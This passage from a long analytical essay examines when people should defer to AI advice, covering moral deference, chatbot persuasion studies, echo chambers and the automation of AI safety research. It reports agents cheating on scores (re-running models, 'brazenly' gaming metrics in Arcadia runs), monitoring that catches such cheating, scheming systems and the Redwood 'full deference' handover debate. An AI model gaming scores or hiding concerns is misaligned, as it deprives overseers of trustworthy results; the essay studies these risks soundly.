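In the first study, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two models a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. Straight after the conversations, people who had talked to the deontological model scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on *D* than the other group, and those who had talked to the utilitarian model scored 0.98 higher on *U*. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. Memory could also explain part of the lasting difference, because the final test reused the dilemmas that people had discussed.

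The second study avoided this problem by asking 274 Americans about 11 proposed policies that they had not discussed with the model. The deontological model made people more deontological, and more deontological people were less willing to vote for each policy. The policies included abortion rights and gun restrictions, but also the death penalty, so a test for left-wing or right-wing slant could miss the effect. The utilitarian model had no comparable effect on policy views. The evidence on voting is weaker than the evidence on moral leanings, because the researchers randomly assigned people to models but only observed a correlation between people's leanings and their willingness to vote for the policies.

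A utilitarian and a deontologist would disagree about which model had improved its users' judgment and which had damaged it.

### Why deferring on morality seems wrong

Long before chatbots, philosophers noticed that people treat moral advice differently from other advice. If a mechanic says your car needs a new serpentine belt, it isn't odd to just believe it. But as Nguyen notes, something seems wrong with believing that medical euthanasia is immoral only because somebody told you so.

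The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued that the suspicion people feel about moral deference is a puzzle for moral realists, who think that moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone believes. If they are right, some people presumably know those answers better than others, and deferring to those people should be no stranger than asking a geographer where Tartu is.

One explanation is that nobody can identify the experts. McGrath points out that morality has no equivalent of an eye test, so we can't check whose moral judgment is good without relying on someone's moral views. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, says a moral expert needs both unusual moral knowledge and a standing that gives other people good reason to trust their advice. An adviser can have the knowledge without the standing, so a chatbot could give excellent moral advice that its users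 have no good reason to accept.

Cholbi also argues that a real expert must know the correct moral theory and use it to support their advice. By that standard, one of Lyu's two models might be closer to an expert than the other, but deciding which would require settling a long-standing dispute in ethics.

A second explanation is that someone who defers doesn't understand why the answer is right. Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that morality requires people to understand why an act is wrong, as well as to know that it is. If you give up meat only because a friend says that eating it is wrong, you can't explain your choice, and you won't know whether to give up oysters too.

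*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* objects that deferring seems suspicious even when it doesn't reduce your understanding. Its example is a case where you will discuss your decision afterwards with a panel of excellent moral philosophers, so you will understand the issue whether or not you defer now. Not everyone will share this intuition. Someone who takes advice in an emergency and thinks it through later seems quite sensible.

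The same paper's third explanation is that other people are usually just our peers in morality. There are ordinary reasons to defer on a moral decision; for example, a teacher who is angry with a disruptive student might ask a less biased colleague to suggest the grade. But apart from differences in bias, alertness and factual knowledge, the adviser is no better placed than you are, so replacing your judgment with theirs gains you nothing. Even philosophers who think you should give a peer's opinion equal weight don't think you should ignore your own.

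A chatbot may have far more information about custody law than you do, and it has no grudge against your ex-husband. But it has only your side of the story, and its training may have made it likely to agree with you. You could reasonably defer to it about the law and still doubt its answer about who behaved badly.

In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that deferring can be the right thing to do even if something about it remains unattractive. Suppose someone has learned from experience that they support their country's wars too readily, and they have a friend with better judgment. If the friend is right about 90% of wars and the person is right about 70%, insisting on their own judgment adds 20 percentage points to the chance of supporting an unjust war. Other people would bear that risk for the sake of one person's moral independence.

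This argument is strong when you know who is more reliable. It is much weaker for chatbots, because nobody knows the percentages. The person in the example learned about their weakness by looking back on earlier wars, which took years and some good judgment.

McGrath's argument also seems to imply that you should go along with the majority if you have no more reason to suspect error in your opponents than in yourself. Many people would reject this. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, sees nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but by this reasoning would have to become confident that it is wrong because a large majority of Americans told a pollster so. A chatbot that reports the average view in a culture would give much the same guidance.

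Sherman replies that you can have reason to trust one side more without first settling who is right. The advantage you claim for it must meet three conditions:

1. Most people who have an opinion on the matter agree that it is an advantage.
2. Even the people who lack it would probably admit this if they thought about it.
3. There is a plausible explanation of why they haven't noticed that they lack it.

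Willingness to consider that you might be wrong is a good example. People who refuse to consider this will never correct their mistakes, and most people can see this fault in their opponents.

This helps people assess chatbots, because some faults count against an adviser whatever your moral views. If a husband and wife each describe the same quarrel to a chatbot and it sides with whoever is asking, both can see that its verdict is worthless. One person can test for this by also describing the quarrel from the other side. An adviser that passes may still be wrong, so the test is better for rejecting advisers than for choosing one. People may also disagree about who meets Sherman's conditions. Sherman uses them to defend same-sex marriage, but opponents may deny that they are the dogmatic ones.

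### How a runaway echo chamber forms

Without an independent test, people have to choose moral advisers by their own moral judgment. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people trust an AI adviser less when it reasons like a utilitarian, and that their trust depends on its accuracy and on whether they are comfortable with its moral reasoning. Relying on that comfort is reasonable if their moral judgment is sound, but otherwise they risk what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber, in which they choose advisers who reinforce their mistakes.

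Take a man who believes that forgiving people is weak. The trap closes roughly like this:

1. His sister forgets his birthday, and he wants to know whether to stop speaking to her.
2. He considers several advisers. The one who recommends a friendly phone call seems feeble to him, and the one who talks about self-respect seems wise.
3. The second adviser tells him to cut her off, and gives reasons he hadn't thought of.
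4. By his own standards these are good reasons, so he concludes that the adviser sees further than he does.
5. He is now surer that forgiveness is weak, and he judges the next adviser by that stricter standard.

He sought a second opinion, listened to the reasons and revised his views, so he has been neither lazy nor dishonest. Nguyen argues that these good habits make things worse when the judgment behind them is bad and no independent check can expose it.

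A model that adapts to its user removes the search in step 2. The man no longer has to find an adviser who shares his flaw, because the chatbot can pick it up from the way he describes his sister. He also loses a warning sign, because when he chose between human advisers, he at least knew that one of them disagreed. Now he hears only the chatbot, which agrees with him and seems to have no stake in the matter. By Goldman's formula, an adviser that would have agreed with him whatever he believed adds no evidence.

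Friends also provide a check on your behaviour that people rarely notice. Nguyen argues that if you have good friends and none of them has complained about your behaviour lately, you can take some comfort, because they would probably have told you if something was wrong. A chatbot mostly responds only when prompted and has only the information you give it, so a lack of complaints from it isn't evidence that you have behaved well.

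A model that resisted the man would interrupt the process at step 3 by giving him an objection he hadn't selected. He might then decide that the model was feeble too and switch to another. A model that always objected wouldn't solve the problem either, because its objections would carry as little information as constant agreement, and they would unsettle people whose judgment is sound. Resistance helps if the model pushes back when the user is wrong, but to build such a model, a developer needs a view about what is wrong. The man would then depend more on the developer's moral judgment and less on his own. Lyu's experiments suggest that such a model could change his mind, for better or worse.

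Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people used a flattering, challenging or balanced chatbot. People who used the challenging chatbot were no more inclined to work things out for themselves than those who used the flattering one. Oracle-like requests made up 5.5% of messages to the challenging chatbot, 5.4% to the flattering one and 4.4% to the balanced one.

Nguyen considers a more radical option, which is to stop selecting advisers and let everyone influence you. In computer simulations by the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner, this worked only if the most confident people were also the most likely to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched. A chatbot that averages its training text comes close to letting everyone influence it, and its confident tone doesn't indicate whether it is right.

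### Facts for AI, judgment for people

If moral deference is risky, an obvious response is to restrict AI to other questions, which is roughly what Schneier (2025) proposes in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*. Schneier argues that people should want an AI system to judge whether a tumour is cancerous if it does so better than a doctor, but that people should keep deciding what is right, especially when values conflict. Machines might still apply rules that people have already settled and hand back the hard cases.

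Real decisions often contain both kinds of question. Suppose a scan shows a small lump, and a well-tested AI system puts the chance of cancer at 8%. Doctors can score such estimates against later biopsies, so this part belongs with the AI. Whether to have a biopsy also depends on how the patient compares two mistakes. If missing a cancer would be *M* times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the biopsy is worth having when

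$$p \times M > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{M+1}$$

where *p* is the chance of cancer. A patient who thinks missing a cancer would be 19 times as bad should have the biopsy at anything above 5%. One who thinks it would be nine times as bad should wait unless the chance is above 10%. At 8% they should make different choices, and neither has made a mistake about the facts.

Schneier's division works well here if the system reports the 8%. But many people would want a plain answer, and a system that labels scans "suspicious" or "clear" needs a cut-off. If its designers set the cut-off at 10%, the first patient is told "clear" and never learns there was a decision to make. The label looks like a fact, but it depends on the designers' view of how bad each mistake would be.

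AI can also help with the part that Schneier reserves for people. Suppose the lump is a slow-growing cancer, and surgery would probably prolong the patient's life but leave them incontinent. The patient should judge how much that matters, but they have never lived with incontinence and may be wrong about what it would be like. An AI summary of what thousands of other patients said about it could improve their judgment without replacing it.

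So Schneier's rule is a good guide to who should make the final decision, but it doesn't help much in choosing which questions to ask an AI system. It would be more useful for the system to answer part of each question, by giving the probability and explaining what the choice depends on, and for the patient to decide how much each consideration matters.

### Verdicts and considerations

The same idea applies to moral advice in general. An adviser can give the man a verdict, such as that he should forgive his sister, or a consideration to weigh for himself, such as that she spent the week of his birthday in hospital with their father.

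*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) explains why this difference matters. You need a reason to trust the source if you accept a verdict because of who gave it, but the source matters much less if you assess the reasons yourself, since even a liar can make a good point. Weighing reasons also builds the understanding that Hills cares about, because you can use them again in the next case.

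However, people may not weigh the reasons they are given. Landes and colleagues ran three studies on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. AI-written advice was equally persuasive whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human philosopher, even though people rated the human as more trustworthy. Whether the AI had previously given them good or bad advice also made no difference. In the third study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, while obviously absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, likewise found that they accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether from a chatbot or a human adviser.

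Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer one answer at a time, as long as the answer seems good enough. This fits the results, but the reasons for picking up litter are easy to think of, so a recommendation without reasons may have prompted people to supply their own. In that case, they were thinking, and the written reasons were redundant. A test with reasons that people would not have thought of could distinguish the two explanations.

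Even someone who carefully weighs every consideration an AI adviser raises depends on it to raise the important ones. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her elderly mother into a care home. The chatbot mentions the cost, the risk of falls and her own exhaustion, but not that her mother badly wants to stay at home. She can assess each point it lists and check some of them, but she can't assess one it leaves out. If the list is one-sided, she may adopt the chatbot's conclusion while believing she reached it independently.

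She also weighs the list with her own judgment, so asking for considerations offers little protection against a runaway echo chamber. The man in the earlier example went wrong partly because he found his adviser's reasons convincing. Asking for considerations therefore makes a user less dependent on the adviser's judgment, but the user still depends on the adviser's choice of material. A user can reduce that dependence too, by asking for the strongest case against their own view or by talking to someone who knows the family and may notice what is missing.

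Developers could make chatbots give fewer verdicts, but users may not prefer the result. Cheng and colleagues trained four small models to do this and showed people pairs of answers, one with a verdict and one without. People preferred the answer without a verdict 46% of the time. When asked which answer would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the one without a verdict 53% of the time, which is too close to half to count as a preference. Preference-based training can amplify even a 54% preference for verdicts. By the formula for the optimal policy given earlier, with the same β of 0.1, a model that started out giving verdicts half the time would end up giving them about five times out of six.

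## AI safety research that people cannot easily check

AI developers may come to rely on AI systems for judgments that affect everybody, such as whether the next generation of AI is safe to build. Some safety research resembles programming, because a score shows whether an idea worked. The rest is closer to moral advice. It includes predicting how a system that doesn't exist yet will behave, deciding which dangers deserve the most attention, and saying when to stop.

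Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, explains why developers might hand over to AI the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, known as alignment research. Making superintelligence safe is plausibly a huge amount of difficult work that may have to be done very fast, and human researchers are slow and scarce. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that a co-founder of Anthropic sees a 60% chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of that year.

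Two studies from August 2026, both done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, give very different impressions of how ready AI systems are for this.

### Ten failures with a score

In the first, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The ten included deception, sycophancy and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each one, the process went roughly like this:

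1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five "automated researchers", all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model.
4. Each automated researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it.
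5. They shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each test:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that goes from 60% honest answers to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to 100% (0.3/0.4). The program takes the geometric mean of this score over several tests, so a method scores zero overall if even one test shows no improvement.

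The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents never saw, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with at least a year's experience had up to eight hours to devise a method, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI system closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

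Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was lopsided. The people could not run their idea, look at the score and revise it, whereas the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study does show that fast, cheap trial and error works very well when there is a score to guide it. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, and the people were paid $150.

A good score doesn't rule out cheating or damage to the model's other abilities. The monitoring caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly by agents that re-ran the same model hoping for a luckier result, but a more reward-seeking system might cheat more cleverly. The evaluation also checked whether each method had damaged the model's other abilities. Instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every drop was small enough to be chance on a test of 200 prompts, so all ten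 methods passed. But if the methods had no effect and the tests were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times (1/2¹⁰). Chen and colleagues accept that their check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

### Ninety-two choices without one

No program can score a research proposal before anyone has done the research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) therefore used experts' opinions as the standard. They had an AI model write 135 proposals for safety research and asked ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs, and revised their scores.

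Before the discussions, the researchers hardly agreed, with one researcher's preference between two proposals matching another's 53% of the time. To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. On the 92 remaining pairs, other researchers' scores favoured the proposal that researcher preferred an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time.

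With so few pairs, the margin of error is wide. For a score of 60%, the 95% margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.10$$

so the true figure could be anywhere from 50%, which is guessing, to 70%. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If 19 people tossed a coin for each pair, the luckiest of them would score about 60% on average. There are some signs of real skill, since Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and improved similarly when it scored the proposals one at a time. But these results come from the same 92 pairs.

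The gap between the model and the researchers is better supported. It is 17 points, with a margin of error of about 13 if the two figures are independent. The true margin is larger because the pairs reuse 50 proposals, some up to ten times.

The other 18 models scored within the range that guessing could produce, the lowest at about 41%. Two of them, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. They may still have some research judgment, because such a small test could easily miss a modest amount.

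A model can also do badly by judging proposals on the wrong criterion. Each proposal answered a question, such as why defences that pass every test fail in real use. The researchers had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models focused on this anyway. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. Hiding the question raised models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points. So part of the gap may come from how models interpret the task, and developers could probably fix that part.

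Models already do better than experts where experiments give feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended research problems and let them design experiments, see the results and design more. The best human expert used 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). TasteVal used different tasks and a newer model than the other benchmark, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Still, the results make it risky to infer that a model that runs experiments well can also choose which research is worth doing.

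### What agreement with experts can show

The 77% is a measure of agreement, and turning it into a measure of accuracy takes strong assumptions. Suppose every pair has a better proposal, and each researcher identifies it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77, \quad \text{which gives } q \approx 0.87$$

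A model that always chose the better proposal would then score 87% rather than 100%, and a model that scored 60% would be choosing the better one about 64% of the time.

But researchers in a small field read the same papers and learn from the same people. If all ten overrate a fashionable technique, they will agree about it, and a model that rates the technique correctly will score lower on the benchmark. This is Goldman's problem of the disciples again. A model with a high score could stand in for researchers when someone wants quick feedback on a proposal, one of the uses Baig and colleagues have in mind, but the score wouldn't show that the model could spot a danger the whole field had missed.

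Readers on the forum LessWrong also objected that the humans in *TASTE* got to talk to each other and the models didn't. One of its creators conceded that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Experts who took more time might reach quite different judgments.

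An earlier benchmark, *TastyBench*, asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations, in order to avoid relying on opinion. Its creators suspect this proxy is flawed. Citations record what other researchers found useful or fashionable, so the measure still depends on opinion.

In the recorded discussions, about a third of the experts' disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently. More care can prevent the first kind of disagreement and experiments may settle the second, but the third resembles the rent-cap example, where two voters accept the same estimates and still vote differently.

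### Handing over the work

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers what would happen if people handed nearly everything over to AI systems, from building safer successors to handling outside threats and deciding on strategy. Under this arrangement, which the post calls full deference, people could not stop the AI systems if they turned out to be seriously misaligned. In partial deference, people hand over only some tasks. They might let AI systems run the experiments but still make the strategic decisions themselves.

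The post mostly sets aside the danger that an AI system is scheming, or only pretending to share its developers' aims. An honest system could still fail. Suppose it has to decide whether to train a more capable successor now or spend another six months on safety. No test can show beforehand which choice is right, and a wrong decision may be impossible to undo. The post therefore says that AI systems need good judgment even where feedback is poor or absent, and must apply it faithfully to work that nobody can check.

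The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect. The hope is that a good enough system would make its successor a little wiser and more trustworthy, and that each successor would do the same for the next. The post calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference", because a ball placed anywhere in a basin rolls towards the bottom.

A toy model with invented numbers shows why the starting point matters so much. In it, each system has a trustworthiness score out of 100, and the edge of the basin is at 70. Each system builds a successor that is on the same side of the edge but 1.5 times as far from it.

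| | First system | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts just inside | 74 | 76 | 79 | 83.5 |
| Starts just outside | 66 | 64 | 61 | 56.5 |

Two systems that began eight points apart end up 27 points apart. A test with a ten-point margin, like TASTE, could not have reliably distinguished them at the start.

The author is "pretty confident" that something like the basin exists but says it's unclear how it works or how hard it is to get into. The author also says nobody really knows what level of alignment and ability would be enough, but suggests aiming for systems that match top human experts in safety research, judgment and strategy. Most of the difficulty is in getting a good start, but given one, the author guesses that the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over rivals.

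Top human experts also disagree strongly about what to do. The author guesses that expert-level judgment would be enough anyway, partly because evidence can clarify many of the disagreements. The TASTE discussions only partly support this, since about as many disagreements came from different priorities as from different expectations about facts.

### Why not wait for a more capable system?

Redwood Research recommends handing over to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, rather than to the most capable ones available. Less capable systems are less likely to scheme, and people can oversee their work more easily, so developers can train them more reliably to pursue the right goals. They would also do less damage if someone stole or misused them. Redwood is also concerned that developers will use safety as an excuse to keep building more powerful systems while putting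 off the work of making a handover go well.

The obvious drawback is lost speed, which the post mostly dismisses. It argues that systems at the minimum level would already work much faster than people, and that the slowest step would be the months people need to prepare the handover.

Whether that is right depends on how much work remains after the handover. Suppose preparation takes three months and the remaining work would take people two years. A system 20 times as fast as people finishes the whole job in 4.2 months, and one 500 times as fast finishes in just over three, so the extra speed gains little. If the remaining work would take people 20 years, the totals are 15 months and 3.5 months, which is a big difference when rivals are close behind. The post's answer is that the first system could decide to hand over to a faster one, after analysing the question for longer than people could.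 That is a reasonable plan if the first system has good judgment, but people would have to take its analysis on trust.

### Testing judgment without an answer key

Nobody can score an AI system's strategic advice directly, so some researchers propose testing how the system reasons. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* suggests "epistemic virtue evals" to check whether a system has the habits people want in a trusted adviser, such as honesty and appropriate confidence. The post predicts that AI advisers with these habits would recognise a runaway process of AI improving AI as dangerous and advise against it.

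It proposes the idea without working out particular tests, but TASTE happens to contain one. Baig and colleagues showed models each pair of proposals in both orders. Swapping the order changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, although the order has no bearing on which proposal is better. Models that were more sensitive to the order tended to agree less with the experts. You can find this fault without knowing which proposal is better, much as the researchers at Waterloo found a bias towards existing policy without knowing the right policy.

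Such a test, like describing a quarrel to a chatbot from both sides, can give people reason to reject an adviser, but passing it doesn't show that the adviser's judgment is good. Developers could also train a model to pass the tests without improving its judgment elsewhere.

A more awkward problem, according to the same post, is that AI companies have an incentive to train away any concerns their models express about AI development. If a model then advised that a new system was safe to build, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had found no danger or had learned not to mention any. Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert with a stake in the answer. Here the model is the expert, and the company that trains it has the stake.

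Another approach is to grade arguments rather than their conclusions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks for subjects without practical feedback. The main one, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), contains 951 critiques of written positions on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and politics. Experts rated each critique on criteria including how central its target was to the position, how successfully it attacked that target, and whether its claims were correct.

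This requires less of the experts than TASTE does. Two people who disagree about whether advanced AI will be dangerous may still agree that a critique attacks a claim the writer never made. They are less likely to agree on whether an objection is strong, because someone who already rejects the conclusion will find objections to it more convincing. A critic that is good at finding flaws in an argument may also not notice what the argument leaves out. A researcher can examine a mistake that an AI reviewer points out in a safety plan, but learns much less when the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

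### Debate between models

Some researchers hope to help people judge difficult questions by having two AI systems argue opposite sides, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Deciding which argument survives criticism may be easier for a person than working out the answer alone.

Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, while the debaters could read and quote them. Human judges got 88% right after a debate, compared with 60% without help. The experiment had an answer key, and a tool confirmed to the judges that quotations came from the story. Debaters arguing about how a future AI system will behave have no such text to quote.

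*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, comes closer to a real dispute. It tested debate on claims about COVID-19, using judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. Judges were about 10% more accurate after hearing two AI systems argue than after hearing one adviser. Sceptical judges improved too, but by less. Debate can therefore help people judge claims on subjects where they hold strong views, at least when researchers can score those claims against known answers.

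For safety research, the nearest evidence is the discussion stage in TASTE, though its participants were people trying to resolve differences, not to win. Discussion alone did not bring the researchers closer to the views of people outside their pair. Agreement with those people was 53% before discussion and 49% after. It rose only for judgments in which researchers were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and these samples were small. One LessWrong reader wondered whether debate between models was the main thing missing. One of TASTE's creators replied that a good reasoning model would probably make better use of the same thinking time by itself, but neither of them had tested this.

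### Deferring in a hurry

Redwood Research, a proponent of full deference to AI, says in a post that it is probably the best strategy available if developers are badly rushed and can't get more time, though the post doesn't argue for this claim. The post also says that deferring in a rush carries "huge risks" and that having more time would be far better.

A large body of automated research could look more convincing than it is. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such research could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. Researchers have to combine many findings into one safety assessment, and the errors in those findings are linked. The forum version of the paper explains that the studies share assumptions and methods, the AI agents share training, and the people supervising them share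 biases.

Suppose a new system is dangerous and each of five studies has a 10% chance of missing the danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 2% chance that a shared false assumption makes every study miss it, the chance that all five miss it is at least 2%, or 2,000 times as high, even though each study could still have the same 10% error rate. Running 50 more studies with the same assumption would not bring that chance below 2%.

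People in a hurry are also less likely to notice problems. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of changes, full of jargon, and researchers who looked through the logs often came away with wrong impressions. When told to raise a score, the models sometimes cheated brazenly, and it was hard to predict when. A long strategic analysis would be even harder to check because it has no such score.

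Delay has its own risks, because a less careful developer might get there first. Suppose deferring now has a 30% chance of ending in disaster, and six more months of preparation would halve that to 15%. If *h* is the chance that a rival causes a disaster in the meantime, waiting is better when

$$(1 - h) \times 0.85 > 0.70, \quad \text{that is, when } h < 18\%$$

Someone should defer now if they fear rivals more than that, and otherwise wait. Much of the disagreement about rushing is over estimates like these, and no track record supports any of them. The developer making the decision also has a commercial reason to overestimate *h*.

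Some of the preparation would be cheap. By the schedule Baig and colleagues describe, their researchers spent about 90 hours in total on reading and discussion. Reducing the margin of error from ten points to three would take roughly 1,000 pairs and, at the same rate, about 1,000 hours of researchers' time, which would cost around $150,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. A developer could then tell a model with modest research judgment from one that is guessing, but a model could still score higher on the larger test by repeating any mistake the researchers share.

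## What the cases show about when to defer

The seven cases differ most in how likely people are to discover an AI system's mistakes. Running a proof checker exposes a false proof, but someone who gets bad advice about their marriage may never find out that it was bad.

| Case | Who would notice an error | How soon | Cost of checking | Is the check independent of the AI? | What training rewarded | Can the harm be undone? |
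|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Anyone who runs a checker | Hours | A powerful computer | Yes | Probably passing a fixed check | Yes |
| Tested code | Testers, or users when it fails | Minutes to years | Writing new tests | Only if the model has not trained on the tests | Passing tests | Usually, but not lost data |
| Everyday facts and choices | Anyone who looks up the facts | Minutes, or never for matters of taste | Low for facts | Yes, for facts | Mostly raters' preferences | Usually |
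| Conspiracy theories | Fact-checkers, and users who look | Minutes, if anyone looks | Low for one claim, high for a whole conversation | Yes, if the user leaves the chat | Mostly raters' preferences | Partly, by a prompt correction |
| Voting advice | Rival parties, or researchers comparing thousands of answers | Days for facts, months for slant | Low for facts, high for slant | Yes for facts, no for values | Mostly raters' preferences | Not before the next election |
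| Moral and personal advice | Perhaps a friend | Possibly never | No agreed check exists | No | Mostly raters' preferences | Often not |
| AI safety research | Researchers, where a score exists | Hours, or too late | A few dollars to months of work | Partly, since reviewers share assumptions | A mixture | Possibly not |

The entries on training are partly inference, because developers rarely publish how they combine the two kinds of reward.

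### Where the contrast holds and where it fails

Checkable and contested questions differ in what could justify deferring to an AI. If Claude produced a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people could accept it without trusting Claude or Anthropic, because anybody could run the proof checker. No such check exists for a verdict on abortion. Ann and Beth, the friends in Elga's example who disagree about abortion, would score the same chatbot's answers differently, so no track record would give both of them a reason to defer to it.

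Checkable tasks and contested questions differ much less in how far AI answers move people. AI advice brought people's choices closer together on subjective tasks as well as objective ones. People also followed wrong answers about films and believed invented evidence for conspiracy theories, though they could have checked both.

Political disagreement about a topic is also a poor guide to whether advice on it can be checked. Checking a Dutch voting aid against a list of candidates showed that it was faulty, but there is no similar way to test advice about moving an elderly mother into a care home.

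A check can also lose value while the question stays the same. For example, passing a test suite is weaker evidence that code works once developers train models to pass it. The important questions for a user are therefore whether a particular check would still catch this system's mistakes and whether anyone will run it.

Consistency tests, such as the one that showed chatbots favouring existing policies, can be run without knowing the correct answers. They help people on opposing sides agree on which advisers to reject, but not on which one to accept.

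### How much weight an authority deserves

Suppose you have found an adviser who is more reliable than you are. You could adopt its answer and set your own reasons aside, which is the view the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends, called preemption. Or you could weigh its answer together with your own reasons, which is called the total evidence view.

The main argument for preemption is based on track records. If an authority is reliably more accurate than you, mixing in your own opinion will usually make you less accurate. For example, you might get 10% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong while an AI system gets 4% wrong, with independent errors.

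| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 864 | 36 |
| You wrong | 96 | 4 |

You and the AI system disagree on 132 questions, and it is right on 96 of them. If you always defer to it, you get 960 right, compared with 930 if you toss a coin whenever you disagree.

But you may sometimes know a fact that the system lacked. Suppose this is true in 20 of the disagreements, and you are right in 15 of those. If you overrule the system in only those 20 cases, you gain 15 correct answers and lose 5, for a total of 970. The total evidence view therefore gives better results if you can recognise the cases where you know more, but preemption is safer if you only think you can.

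Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* applies this dispute to AI and sides with total evidence. Lange argues that the standard objections to preemption are stronger for AI systems than for human experts. An authority may not have considered your reasons, and an AI system's impressive record can make users assume that it has considered everything. Preemption can also keep people trusting a bad authority, and AI systems give few warning signs such as hesitation. Finally, a doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis may end up with no medical reasons.

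On Lange's account, a user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user should defer. In ordinary cases this is the same advice as preemption, and the two differ in practice only in how readily people look for exceptions. According to Lange, doctors and engineers who keep looking for exceptions are also less likely to lose their skills.

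For a voter considering a proposed cap on rents, the condition about validated areas already rules out deferring to a chatbot's overall verdict, because nobody has validated its judgment of how much tenants matter compared with housing supply. The voter may still be able to defer to the chatbot's estimate of how many fewer homes builders would build, if it has a record on such estimates.

A voter can partly apply the condition about bias by testing whether rewording the question changes the advice. But one conversation can't reveal a slant that appears only across thousands of users' conversations.

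Disagreement between authorities gives little guidance here, because some qualified person disagrees with almost any answer to a contested question. The voter must decide who counts as comparably reliable, and that judgment depends on the views in dispute.

The condition about independent reasons is easiest for voters to apply, because they know things about their own lives and priorities that a chatbot doesn't. They can tell the chatbot these things and ask again. The condition works less well for someone with bad judgment, such as the man who thinks forgiveness is weak, because he would count that belief as a reason the chatbot had overlooked.

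So the conditions mostly rule out deferring to an AI on contested questions, and imply that users should treat its arguments like anybody else's. This seems right. Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify for deference even on factual matters. The closest are narrow systems, such as medical imaging tools that have passed rigorous clinical tests and let doctors question odd results.

### Letting an expert decide for you

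In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) count you as deferring to an expert if, whatever choice you face, you would rather it were made using the expert's probabilities than your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

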